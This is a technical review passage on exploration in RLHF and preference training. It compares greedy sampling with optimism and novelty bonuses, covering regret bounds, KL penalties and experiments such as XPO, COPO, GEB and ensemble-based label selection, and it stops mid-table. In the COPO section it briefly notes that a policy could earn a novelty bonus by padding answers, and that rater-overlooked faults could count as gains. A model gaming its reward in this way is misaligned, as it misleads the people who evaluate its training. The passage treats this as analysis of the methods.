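The choice of u matters a lot for long responses. If each token in a 100-token response has a probability of 50%, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The table shows how much each bonus changes when such a response becomes 10% less likely.

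| u under the KL penalty | Bonus, without constants | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 − π | −π | 10⁻³¹ |
| 1/π | 1/π | 10²⁹ |
| 1 + arctanh(1 − π) | arctanh(1 − π) | 0.05 |
| 1 − log π | −log π | 0.11 |

Li and colleagues propose the variants in the first three rows, and the last row is the term that XPO and SELM use. For rare responses, arctanh(1 − π) is almost exactly −½ log π plus a constant, so the third variant is practically XPO's term with half the coefficient. Li and colleagues recognise that the scale varies widely between choices of bonus, so they tune each coefficient by the size of the bonus relative to the rest of the loss.

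GEB applies its bonus only to responses that lost a comparison, so that it doesn't lower the probability of preferred ones. In practice, this pushes the policy further away from the losing responses but, like XPO's term, doesn't specify which other responses to try.

Their theorem shows that GEB satisfies their condition for optimism, but it doesn't bound regret or the number of labels. The condition concerns how common a response is under the reference model, which is only a rough guide to how uncertain the learner is about it. Even after raters have rejected a rare response a hundred times, GEB rewards moving probability away from common responses just as strongly. As with XPO, only the loss on the labelled pairs counteracts this.

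### Why sampling can be enough

The second objection starts from the formula for the optimal policy, π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z. One can read it as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and the optimal policy as the posterior. In the example with A, B and C at β = 1, the reference model gives C odds of 1 to 900 against A. C's two extra points of reward multiply these odds by e², or about 7.4, so the optimal policy gives C odds of about 1 to 122 against A.

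In the Bayesian reading, training moves the policy π towards a fixed target distribution π*, and the policy's shortfall from the optimum is exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*). Even a perfectly trained policy keeps sampling alternatives to the top response, because of the KL penalty; without it, the best policy would put all its probability on that response. This reading assumes the reward is known, so it doesn't show how quickly a learner can find the target.

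*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* addresses that question for a simple algorithm. In each round, the algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference model, a rater compares them, and the algorithm fits a reward function to all the labels so far. The next policy is the exact optimum for the fitted reward, with no bonus. The algorithm is "greedy" because it uses the fitted reward unchanged, but its policy is still random.

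The proof assumes rewards between 0 and 1. In that case exp(r/β) lies between 1 and exp(1/β), and so does its average Z. Every candidate for the optimal policy therefore satisfies

exp(−1/β) ≤ π(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ exp(1/β).

At β = 1, a response that the reference model gives 0.1% of the time has a probability between 0.037% and 0.27% under every candidate. The learner therefore always has some chance of sampling it, and it never becomes likely enough for a delay in finding it to do much harm. An ordinary bandit has no such limits, because the best policy may always choose an arm that the current policy never tries.

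The penalty also reduces the loss from small errors in estimated reward. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference model, with β = 1. If the learner overrates one by 0.2, its policy becomes 55 to 45 and scores 0.0050 below the optimum. If the error is 0.1, the loss is only 0.0012, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. Without a penalty, even a tiny error can make the learner choose the wrong response every time.

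### From small errors to logarithmic regret

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) gives the shortest version of the argument, first for a learner that observes rewards directly.

1. The loss in round t is at most 1/β times the average squared error of the fitted reward, measured on responses from a candidate policy close to the current one.
2. The average squared error on responses from past rounds is roughly proportional to 1/t.
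3. Any two candidate policies differ by a factor of at most exp(2/β) on any response, so the error on the new policy's responses is at most exp(2/β) times the error on past ones.

Adding up 1/t over T rounds gives about log T. With N candidate reward functions and a failure probability of δ, regret is at most of the order of

(1/β) · exp(2/β) · log T · log(NT/δ).

Proofs that use a bonus usually add up errors instead of squared errors. If the error in round t is 1/√t, the errors over 10,000 rounds sum to about 199, while the squared errors sum to only 9.8.

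The original greedy theorem also gives logarithmic regret for preference labels, but its bound has an additional factor, the eluder dimension. The eluder dimension measures how often a learner can encounter responses on which the reward functions that fit its data still disagree, and it can be very large for flexible models. Wang and colleagues remove this factor and extend their result to preference labels.

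Greedy sampling is simpler than earlier optimistic algorithms, but its regret bound contains the exponential factor exp(2/β). The optimistic algorithms achieve logarithmic regret without this factor, though their bounds contain the eluder dimension. Roughly, the greedy bound is smaller when exp(2/β) is below that dimension. If the dimension is 1,000, this requires β to be above about 0.29.

The original paper also covers raters whose preferences don't follow from any reward, such as those who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In this case, the target is the equilibrium of a game between two policies, each optimized to win comparisons under a KL penalty. Regret still grows as log T, but the constant in the proof is as large as exp(9/β).

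For offline data, the paper shows that greedy training without pessimism needs on the order of 1/ε labels to come within ε of the optimum. The number of labels also grows with exp(2/β) and with how poorly the dataset covers the reference model's responses, so there is still a case for pessimism when the KL penalty is weak.

The paper's simulations compare greedy sampling with optimism in a problem with six actions. Contexts and actions are lists of five numbers, β is 1, and the results are averages over five runs. Greedy sampling learned at nearly the same rate as algorithms with bonuses of two sizes, but ended with slightly higher total regret. Further runs at β = 0.5 and β = 0.33 also converged. Even at β = 0.33, exp(1/β) is only about 20, so the simulations don't test the smaller values of β at which the theory allows serious failure.

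### Learning only which response is best

Many applications use a reward model to pick one answer, so the exact probabilities of the others don't matter. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) therefore measures the regret of choosing the response with the highest fitted reward, while the policy that collects the labels stays random. Under the paper's assumptions, the expected total regret from this choice stays below a constant however long training continues. Offline, expected regret falls exponentially with the number of labels.

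The main assumption is that, for every prompt, the best response beats every other by at least a fixed margin Δ. A reward function that picks the wrong winner then predicts clearly different preferences from the true one, so the probability that it still fits the labels best falls exponentially as labels accumulate. The expected losses therefore have a finite sum.

The constant can be very large. If rewards, measured from their average under the reference model, lie between −B and B, Kang's bound for pairwise labels grows in proportion to at least exp(8B/β). With B = 0.5, this factor is 55 at β = 1 and 2 × 10¹⁷ at β = 0.1. His theorem also covers a form of online DPO. Because the constant is exponential, online DPO can fail for 134,000 rounds on a hard problem and still have bounded regret in the long run.

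The margin is also a strong requirement for text. If a correct answer has an equally good paraphrase, the margin is zero, even though either choice is harmless. Kang interprets the condition as separating only responses that differ enough for users to notice. But the condition has to hold under every reward function the learner considers, as well as the true one.

Kang tested the idea on a problem like the one in the earlier simulations, with six actions that were equally likely under the reference model. He drew random problems until he found one with a margin of at least 0.2 across 20,000 contexts, which took 47 draws. In 50 runs at each of three values of β from 0.33 to 1, the learner was choosing the best action almost every time well before round 100. Kang notes that the simulation doesn't meet all his assumptions, since one of the allowed reward functions gives every action the same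 reward. The simulation also can't show whether sampling would find a rare response, because it has none.

### The size of β decides

The positive and negative theorems are consistent when compared at the same β. The table assumes rewards between 0 and 1. The last column shows how many rounds online DPO can stay far below the optimum on the hard two-response problem.

| β | exp(1/β) | exp(2/β) | Rounds without success |
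|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | The lower bound does not apply |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 5 × 10⁸ | The lower bound does not apply |
| 0.05 | 5 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 6 |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 7 × 10⁸⁶ | 134,000 |

The main statement of the greedy theorem has the factor exp(1/β), but the detailed proof for Bradley–Terry labels gives (1/β) · exp(2/β), so the third column is safer to use. At β = 1, the guarantee is useful and a bonus can add little. At β = 0.01, the guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice, and the lower bound shows that passive sampling can fail. At β = 0.05, the proofs are consistent with greedy sampling needing anywhere from a few rounds to more than anyone could run.

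Both kinds of theorem depend on coverage. The coverage coefficient can't exceed exp(1/β). At β = 1, it is at most about 2.7, even for a poor reference model. At β = 0.01, it can be small only if the reference model already produces good responses fairly often.

Results on ordinary bandits with a KL penalty show a similar change. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves that when β is below √(K/T), with K arms and T rounds, every algorithm has a regret of about √(KT) on some bandit, up to a factor of log K. For 10 arms and 100,000 rounds, the threshold is 0.01. Under a stronger penalty, the best achievable regret grows logarithmically with T. Because the threshold falls as T grows, a β that is weak in a short run can be strong in a long one.

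Greedy sampling can avoid the exponential factor. Lee, Hong and Jun (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, prove a bound that grows with 1/β instead, so the factor at β = 0.01 is 100. They assume that preferences depend on a list of d features and that the available responses cover these features well. A learner can then judge a rare response from what raters said about common ones. The coverage assumption fails when a bonus would help most, which is when the excellent response has a feature that none of the common ones have.

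### The penalty in real training

The effect of β depends on the range of the rewards. If rewards span a range R_max instead of 1, every 1/β in the table becomes R_max/β. DPO runs often use a β of about 0.1. If the best and worst responses differ by 5 points, this is equivalent to β = 0.02 in the table, and exp(R_max/β) is about 5 × 10²¹. Coste and colleagues needed penalties of 0.2 and 0.01 under PPO. For runs with verifiable rewards and no penalty, the greedy theorem gives no bound.

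Measured KL divergences are another indication. An optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference policy can be at most R_max/β, because log(π/π_ref) never exceeds that value. Wolf and colleagues recorded divergences of more than 200 in repeated preference training. A policy that far from the reference could be optimal only if R_max/β were at least 200, and the greedy bound would then contain a factor of at least 10¹⁷³. The policy may instead have overshot the optimum, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

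A developer could raise β until the greedy guarantee applies, but this would also change the goal. In the example with A, B and C, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives the excellent response C only 0.6% of the time. Sampling is therefore enough at a large β partly because rare responses no longer matter much.

### What the proofs assume about learning

All the greedy guarantees assume realisability, which means that the true reward or preference function is among the candidates the learner can fit. Under this assumption, the fitting error falls towards zero as labels accumulate. If the assumption fails, for example because every candidate overrates long lists, the error levels off above zero and regret grows in proportion to T. A bonus wouldn't correct this either, since the model still couldn't represent the raters' preferences.

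The bounds also contain log N, where N is the number of candidate reward functions. With a million candidates this is only about 14, but a neural network can represent infinitely many functions. The proofs extend to infinite sets by replacing N with the number of functions needed to approximate all the others, which can be extremely large for a large network.

The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that each round ends with the exact optimal policy. The limits of exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) apply to that policy, but a network trained by gradient descent can fall outside them. At β = 1, the probability of C would never fall below 0.037% under the exact policy. If reinforcing other answers pushed it down to one in a billion, ordinary sampling would practically never find C again, whatever β was. The greedy algorithm avoids this by computing each new policy from the reference model. This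 may partly explain why Wolf and colleagues found it safer to restart from the reference model in every round than to continue from the last trained policy.

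## Experiments that add a bonus to preference training

In theory, a bonus should help most when the KL penalty is weak and the reference model rarely gives the best responses. Most experiments have used easier conditions, with everyday chat prompts, models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and three rounds of labels from a simulated rater. The bonuses usually raised benchmark scores by a few percentage points at most, and the gains were often no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

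The experiments with fresh labels all run online DPO on thousands of prompts at a time, with or without a bonus. Several studies measure the result with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. The score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins, and a length-controlled version corrects for GPT-4's tendency to prefer longer answers.

### The first test of XPO

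The XPO experiments started from a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on examples to follow instructions. Each of the three training rounds used a set of about 20,000 prompts, and a preference model of the same size chose the better of two responses. The baseline was the same training with the bonus coefficient α set to zero.

After three rounds, XPO had a length-controlled win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval, compared with 27.3% for the baseline. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, it scored 27.2 against 24.9. XPO also scored higher on GSM8K (76.0% against 72.9%), where the baseline fell below the starting model's 73.5%. But the developers warn that scores on the chat benchmarks can vary by 3 to 4 points between random seeds. Each method was run only once, so the gains of about 2 points on those benchmarks could easily be due to chance.

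They also tested a model that other researchers had trained without a bonus, using the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt as the training pair. It scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval, higher than XPO, and 23.1 on Arena-Hard, lower than XPO. This method needs four times as many responses, but generating them takes little effort if a program labels them. A fair test of a bonus should therefore include a baseline that puts the same effort into extra samples.

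### Counting responses with coin flips

XPO's bonus lowers the probability of ordinary responses without keeping track of which alternatives the policy has already tried. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, use a bonus that does depend on experience. Their method, COPO, maximises the negative of the DPO loss plus

α · E[1/√(N(x, y) + λ)],

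where the average is over the policy's own responses y to prompts x, and N estimates how often earlier responses resembled y. With their setting of λ = 0.01, the bonus is 10 for a count of zero, about 1 for a count of one and 0.1 for a count of 100. This is the bonus of Strehl and Littman, moved from a table of states to a language model.

Since responses almost never recur, COPO estimates N with a small "coin-flipping" network, a technique from classic reinforcement learning. It works as follows.

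1. Each time a response occurs, the program flips 20 fair coins and attaches the results, written as +1 or −1, to the response as its label.
2. The network learns to predict these labels from the response's features, with squared error as the loss.
3. The coins are random, so the best the network can do for a response that has occurred m times is to predict the average of its m labels.
4. The average of m fair coins has an expected square of exactly 1/m. The mean square of the 20 outputs therefore estimates 1/N, and its square root estimates 1/√N.

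Suppose a response has occurred four times and one of its coins came up +1, −1, −1 and −1. The best prediction for that coin is the average, −0.5, and its square is 1/4, which matches 1/N for a count N of 4. Another coin might come up twice each way and give zero, so the method averages the squares over 20 coins. The estimate of 1/N is still typically off by about 30% and the bonus by about 15%, but that is accurate enough to tell a count of 4 from a count of 100.

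The counting network has only two layers, with 32 and 20 units, and its input features are the 4,096 numbers in the language model's last hidden state. These features let the network estimate a count for a response that has never occurred. If three paraphrases have almost the same hidden state and two of them have occurred twice each, the network has to give all three about the same output, so the third has an estimated count of about 4 and a bonus of about 0.5.

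COPO's count estimate is less reliable for a response unlike anything in the training data, because the network has not been trained on labels for such responses. The bonus would be large, as intended, if the network's outputs were large, but it would almost disappear if they were near zero, since that would imply a very high count. COPO therefore depends on how its network extrapolates, as random network distillation does.

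The policy also has to generate a novel response before that response can benefit from the bonus. The bonus is an average over the policy's own responses, so a response with a probability of one in a million contributes almost nothing to it, however novel. Bai and colleagues generated new responses at temperature 0, which means always taking the most probable next token. Each prompt therefore gets one response per round, and that response can change only if the policy's weights change.

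The count can also overstate how much the learner has learned about the reward. Like SELM, COPO compares one new response with two stored ones and trains on the best and worst of the three, so a new response that ranks second raises the count but is left out of the training pair.

Bai and colleagues present a regret bound of order √T for a version with linear rewards, but the proof has a gap. It adds up the bonuses as if each label gave information about a single response's features, whereas a comparison gives information only about the difference between two responses' features. If both responses have the same features, the label adds no information, so the uncertainty behind the bonus should not shrink.

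### COPO's lead before it could explore

Bai and colleagues compared COPO with online DPO and SELM on two models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with about 60,000 examples, and divided them between the rounds. The rater was PairRM, a ranking model with only 0.4 billion parameters. They repeated the Llama experiment with a fifth of the data.

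In the first round, the new responses come from the starting model whether or not the training loss includes a bonus. A bonus can therefore improve the data only from the second round on, and any gain in the first round must have another cause. The table shows each method's lead over DPO without a bonus, in percentage points on length-controlled AlpacaEval, and includes XPO's own test for comparison.

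| Method and starting model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, Llama-3-8B | −1.1 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| SELM, Zephyr-7B | 0.0 | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| SELM, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +0.2 | −0.4 | +1.5 |
| COPO, Zephyr-7B | +5.9 | +5.1 | +4.7 |
| COPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +2.8 | +0.4 | +2.4 |
| SELM, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fifth of the data | +1.2 | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| COPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fifth of the data | +1.7 | +2.1 | +3.6 |

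With the full data, XPO and SELM had no lead after the first round and a small one after the third. Successful exploration would produce this pattern, but every figure is within the variation that XPO's developers reported. COPO had its largest lead in the first round, before its bonus could have affected which responses the rater saw, so better data can't explain that lead.

One possible cause is the training method. Bai and colleagues trained COPO with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, while the baselines updated all their weights. On the Llama model, they tried bonus weights (α) of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, but not zero, which would have separated the effect of LoRA from that of the bonus. COPO's first-round lead was 2.8 points at α = 0.1 and still 2.0 points with a bonus ten times weaker, so much of the lead probably comes from something other than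 the bonus.

The experiment with less data is better evidence that exploration helps, because COPO's lead grew in each round. This result also fits the theory, which predicts that exploration matters more when existing data cover fewer of the good responses. However, the difference in training method could still explain some of the lead, and a single run can't show whether the lead would grow again.

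COPO's advantage over SELM also depends on whether win rates are corrected for length. On the Llama model, COPO led by 0.9 points after three rounds with the correction but trailed by 1.8 points without it, even though the two methods' answers were about equally long. On Zephyr, COPO's answers became 5% longer between the second and third rounds, and its uncorrected win rate rose while the corrected one fell. Bai and colleagues suspect that the bonus rewards longer answers because they differ from earlier ones. A model could easily earn a novelty bonus by padding its answers, though DPO's answers on Zephyr were almost as long without one.

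Changing the rater made a bigger difference than adding a bonus. Replacing PairRM with an 8-billion-parameter reward model raised SELM's score on the Llama model from 34.7% to 39.2% and COPO's from 35.5% to 41.8%. COPO's lead over SELM grew from 0.9 to 2.6 points. Bai and colleagues plausibly attribute the larger lead to COPO's wider range of responses, which a weak rater may label wrongly.

### Four bonuses under one protocol

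The experiments above used different models, raters and training settings, so their scores can't be used to rank the bonuses. Li and colleagues ran XPO, SELM, VPO and their own bonus, GEB, in the same loop. They trained Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 and an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B for three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the rater. They then sampled 64 responses to each held-out prompt and measured how often the trained model beat its starting model. The comparison leaves out SE-POPO, the method whose guarantee doesn't grow exponentially with the reward range.

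The control was a "failed bonus", the basic form that cancels out under a KL penalty. The table shows win rates with that penalty.

| Method | Mistral | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| Failed bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB, range of three variants | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

The failed bonus has the same scores as DPO because the two losses are identical, so this result adds no experimental evidence. The failed bonus is a more informative control under other penalties, where it doesn't cancel and should pull the policy back towards the reference model. With the Hellinger distance, it lowered the win rate by 1.2 points on Mistral and 2.9 on Llama. With the forward KL divergence, it lowered the win rate by 3.6 points on Mistral but raised it by 0.6 on Llama. Three of these four results are in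 the direction that Li and colleagues predict.

XPO, SELM and VPO did not improve on DPO overall. Their scores on the two models differ from DPO's by between −1.5 and +1.3 points, and the six differences average −0.1. None of the three beat DPO on both models by more than the noise. The bonuses may still be useful, because each score comes from one run and the best settings may differ between set-ups. But the small gains that XPO and SELM showed in earlier tests did not appear reliably under a common protocol.

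GEB did better. Li and colleagues repeated the GEB and DPO runs five times. On Mistral with the KL penalty, DPO averaged 77.5% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, while the three GEB variants averaged between 79.6% and 80.6%. On Llama, DPO averaged 72.9% and GEB between 73.9% and 74.6%. Across both models and all three penalties, all 18 GEB averages were above the corresponding DPO average, and 13 of the differences had a p-value below 0.05. The 18 tests are not independent, since each DPO average appears in three of them, but a consistent gain of one to three points is unlikely to be due to chance.

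Even with the repeats, GEB kept some advantage over DPO because Li and colleagues chose the strength of its bonus by performance, while DPO has no such setting to tune. If five settings were equally good and scores varied by one point between runs, the best of the five would still appear about 1.2 points better than average. Repeating the chosen setting with new seeds corrects for most of this effect, but SELM, XPO and VPO had no repeats.

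The win rates may also depend too much on one reward model, which probably both labelled the training pairs and scored the final responses. If it did, they measure how well the policy learned to produce responses that this model scores highly. Results on AlpacaEval, which GPT-4 judged, were more mixed. For Llama with the KL penalty, DPO scored 25.7%, and the three GEB variants scored 28.3%, 26.1% and 24.9%. On the MATH-500 benchmark, all three variants beat DPO's 67.6%. The best reached 71.0%, which is 17 more problems out of 500, but Li and colleagues report no repeats for either benchmark.

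### Whether the policy sampled rarer responses

A bonus could raise scores by changing the optimisation without making the policy explore more. To check for exploration, Li and colleagues computed the log-probability, under the reference model, of each response sampled in the last round. The GEB policies produced more responses with low log-probabilities than the DPO policy did, as intended.

Longer responses could produce the same shift in log-probability. If each token contributes −0.5 on average, a 300-token response has a log-probability of −150 and a 360-token response has −180, even if both are equally ordinary. To show that GEB finds new kinds of answer, one would have to compare responses of equal length or measure their content.

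GEB hardly made the wording of the responses more varied. Li and colleagues measured the share of single words and of two-, three- and four-word sequences that were distinct. The largest relative increase over DPO was 1.6%, and two of the twelve comparisons showed a small decrease. GPT-4 rated the responses about as coherent as DPO's. The bonus apparently changed the policy slightly, toward responses that were somewhat less typical but still made sense.

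Li and colleagues designed two further tests in which good responses are rare. One is a bandit with 1,000 arms, the best of which starts with a very low probability of being chosen. After 5,000 rounds with 32 comparisons each, DPO had settled on an inferior arm because it never sampled the best one, while all three GEB variants found it. This confirms that the failure the theory describes can occur in practice, though a bandit with a separate parameter for each arm is much simpler than a language model.

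In the other test, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. They removed the problems it solved within two attempts, which left about 12,000. Each training pair had one correct and one wrong solution. A program checked the answers, so the labels did not depend on a reward model's judgment. The table shows pass@16.

| Benchmark | DPO | GEB, range of three variants |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.8% | 92.8–93.0% |
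| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 64.6–65.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 28.2–29.5% |

These gains are larger than those on chat prompts, and they appear where a bonus should help in theory. Because they are gains in pass@k, they can't come merely from producing the usual answer more often. The AIME result is the weakest of the three, because a six-point gain on 30 problems is fewer than two problems. The experiment would be more convincing with repeated runs and a baseline that used extra sampling to find more correct solutions.

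The coefficients in this experiment raise a doubt about what the code computed. They were 50 for the bonus based on −π, 0.05 for the one based on 1/π and 0.000005 for the arctanh version. If a model gives each token of a 300-token solution a probability of 90%, the whole solution has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The DPO loss starts at 0.69. The −π bonus would add about 10⁻¹² to it, which is too small to have an effect, and the 1/π bonus would add about 3 × 10¹², which would overwhelm the labels. The code presumably uses a rescaled probability, such as an average per token. If so, the theorem about whole responses doesn't directly describe the method that produced these scores.

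Three rounds is also a small number for a test of exploration. The bonus can influence which responses get labels only in the second and third rounds, whereas XPO's theorem assumes that the policy is updated after every comparison. Large batches make training practical, but they leave few opportunities to use earlier labels to guide which responses are sampled next.

### Curiosity with a frozen reward model

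In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) use a bonus to counter the loss of diversity during preference training. They collect no new labels and keep the reward model fixed, so diversity is the goal rather than a means of learning the reward.

One method adapts the curiosity module from video games to PPO. A small forward model predicts the hidden state after each token from the token itself and the hidden state of the text before it. The prediction error becomes a bonus for the token, but only if the token was not the policy's most probable choice. About 20% of tokens qualify. Adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, so the error mainly reflects how little the forward model has trained on similar text, much as in random network distillation.

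The forward model's errors shrink during training, but normalisation cancels most of the resulting decline in the bonus. To keep training stable, Sun and colleagues normalise the bonuses within each response by subtracting their mean and dividing by a measure of their spread. If that measure is the population standard deviation, errors of 2, 4 and 6 become −1.2, 0 and 1.2, and so do errors of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The most surprising tokens in a response therefore continue to receive a bonus even when the forward model predicts all of them well. This would be a fault in a method for learning the reward, because the proofs require the bonus to fade, but it does less harm when the aim is lasting variety.

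Sun and colleagues trained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and following UltraFeedback instructions. For each of 2,000 prompts, they sampled ten responses and measured the share of word sequences that were distinct, averaged over sequences of one to five words. The table shows this measure for the summaries, along with the average score from the reward model used in training.

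| Model | Distinct, before PPO | Distinct, PPO | Distinct, with curiosity | Reward, PPO | Reward, with curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 3.33 | 3.49 |

Curiosity restored between 8% and 51% of the variety in wording that PPO had removed from the summaries, without lowering the reward. Sun and colleagues also measured variety in meaning, using a network to compare the content of the ten responses. On this measure, curiosity recovered only 6% to 18% of the loss, so much of the added variety was in how the models phrased the same points.

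On UltraFeedback, the curiosity bonus increased the share of distinct word sequences by 9% to 23% compared with ordinary PPO. The reward rose for two models and fell by at most 0.03 for the other two. For three of the four models, the wording was also more varied than before PPO.

Applying the bonus to every token, instead of only the 20% that qualified, did not make the summaries more diverse and lowered Gemma-2B's reward from 0.95 to 0.88. This supports the decision to reward only less likely choices. A stronger KL penalty also increased diversity but reduced the reward. The curiosity bonus increased diversity at both penalty strengths that Sun and colleagues tried.

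The training reward alone can't rule out overoptimisation, so an outside check is useful. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 marks out of ten, all four models trained with curiosity scored 0.10 to 0.47 points higher than those trained without it. More varied sampling may have helped PPO find better responses under the same reward. In one training run, the curiosity model took 2,500 steps to reach about the same reward that ordinary PPO reached after 4,640.

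Human evaluators judged only diversity. They compared sets of five responses on a sample of 25 prompts and preferred the curiosity model's sets more often for all four models. In the experiments with fresh labels, other models or programs supplied both the labels and the scores. If a bonus led a policy to a response that people would value but the simulated rater did not, training would discard it. If the bonus led to a fault that both the rater and GPT-4 overlooked, the fault would count as an improvement on the benchmark.

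## Experiments that choose which comparisons to label

An exploration bonus changes the policy's training objective, so a badly sized bonus can make the responses worse. Another approach keeps the policy's reward unchanged and uses uncertainty only to choose which two responses the rater compares. A wrong uncertainty estimate then wastes the rater's time, but the policy still trains on the ordinary reward. The largest reported saving in labels is tenfold, although two recent studies found that common selection rules do no better than picking pairs at random.

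### Many heads on one backbone

These methods need a reward model that also estimates how uncertain its scores are. An epistemic neural network does this with one large shared backbone and many small networks, called heads. The backbone, usually the language model without its output layer, turns a prompt and a response into a list of numbers, and each head turns that list into a score. The heads train on the same labels from different random starting weights, so their scores tend to be similar for responses like those already labelled and can differ for others. Methods that use ensembles for caution subtract this disagreement from the reward, whereas the methods in this section use it only to choose which comparisons to label.

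The heads could still become too similar, because they share a backbone and a dataset. To prevent this, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) penalises each head for moving away from its starting weights. Asghari and colleagues instead pair each trainable head with a fixed random network and add the two outputs. Training makes the sums agree where there are labels, while the fixed networks keep them different elsewhere.

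Suppose five heads predict how often the first response in a pair would win.

| Pair | Predictions of the five heads | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two paraphrases | 48%, 49%, 50%, 51%, 52% | 50% | 0.0002 |
| Two different answers | 10%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 90% | 50% | 0.1 |

The next label is equally unpredictable for both pairs, with a variance of 0.25, so a rule based on how close predictions are to 50% would rate them equally. For the paraphrases, nearly all of that variance is irreducible randomness. For the different answers, 0.1 of the 0.25 comes from disagreement between the heads, which more labels could remove. If we treat the heads as five equally likely hypotheses, a win for the first response raises its predicted win rate from 50% to 70% for the different answers, but only to 50.04% for the paraphrases.

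Measuring disagreement about win rates also avoids the problem of arbitrary score levels. But the method works only as well as the heads' disagreement reflects the model's actual uncertainty. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, call capturing this uncertainty a key challenge for large reward models. They instead track uncertainty in a small subspace of the network's weights using a Kalman filter, which updates estimates as data arrive.

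### Better questions for a fixed language model

In *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) had proposed exploring with an ensemble and Thompson sampling, but tested it only in deliberately simple simulations. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested the idea on a real language model, Gemini Nano, which they kept fixed while training a reward model with ten heads on the labels. For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidate responses, and an exploration rule picked two of them for a simulated rater, built on the larger Gemini Pro, to compare.

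The experiments compared four rules for choosing which two responses to label. Passive exploration takes two sampled responses without selecting among them. Boltzmann exploration favours responses with high estimated rewards and ignores uncertainty. Infomax picks the pair whose predicted win rate varies most between heads. Double Thompson sampling draws a head at random and takes the response it scores highest, then keeps drawing heads until one scores a different response highest.

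Suppose six heads rank response A first and four rank B first. Double Thompson sampling will always compare A with B. Infomax may instead compare C with D if the heads disagree most about which of those two is worse, even though all ten heads agree that both are bad.

To measure progress, Dwaracherla and colleagues had the reward model choose the best of 100 new responses, and the simulated rater compared it with an ordinary response from Gemini Nano. Averaged over five runs, double Thompson sampling did best. It matched the performance that passive exploration reached with 30,000 labels while using about a tenth as many. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, probably because it kept requesting labels for responses already known to be poor.

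Part of the tenfold reduction in labels may come from how the learners stored their data. Each kept only its latest 3,200 labels for training. By the time passive exploration had collected 30,000 labels, it had discarded nearly nine in ten, whereas double Thompson sampling reached the same performance with most of its labels still in use. A passive learner that kept all its labels might have needed fewer than 30,000.

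### Choosing pairs while the policy learns

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended this work in March 2026 by also training the language model. Their policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the simulated rater was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. The complete method, which they call information-directed exploration, repeats four steps.

1. Take 64 new prompts and sample 16 responses to each from the current policy.
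2. For each prompt, compute the predicted win rate of every possible pair under each of 100 heads. Send the pair with the highest variance to the rater.
3. Update the reward model on the 64 new labels.
4. Update the policy using a separate main head, which gives a single estimate of the reward.

The 100 heads affect only which comparisons the rater labels, since the policy never receives a reward for uncertainty. They add well under 5% to the number of parameters.

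Asghari and colleagues give examples of what the variance rule selects before any training. For a prompt to classify a comment about water intake as positive or negative, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral." The heads could therefore already distinguish a change in meaning from a change in wording, which is hard to do by counting responses.

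Fewer than 20,000 labels, collected over about 300 rounds of feedback, were enough to match offline training on 200,000 labels. But most experiments with bonuses had three rounds. The policy can also move far from its starting point, because the KL penalty ties it to a moving average of its own recent weights instead of a fixed reference model.

The variance rule is the same as infomax, which performed worse than double Thompson sampling in the earlier experiment. It may succeed here because the policy improves. As poor responses disappear from the 16 candidates, the remaining disagreements are more often about responses worth knowing about. Asghari and colleagues don't compare the two rules, so this explanation is untested.

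### Separating exploration from online updating

Exploration can't be credited with all of the tenfold saving, because the complete method differs from offline training in several ways. Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms.

| Algorithm | Source of the labelled responses | Affirmative nudge | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | No | Random |
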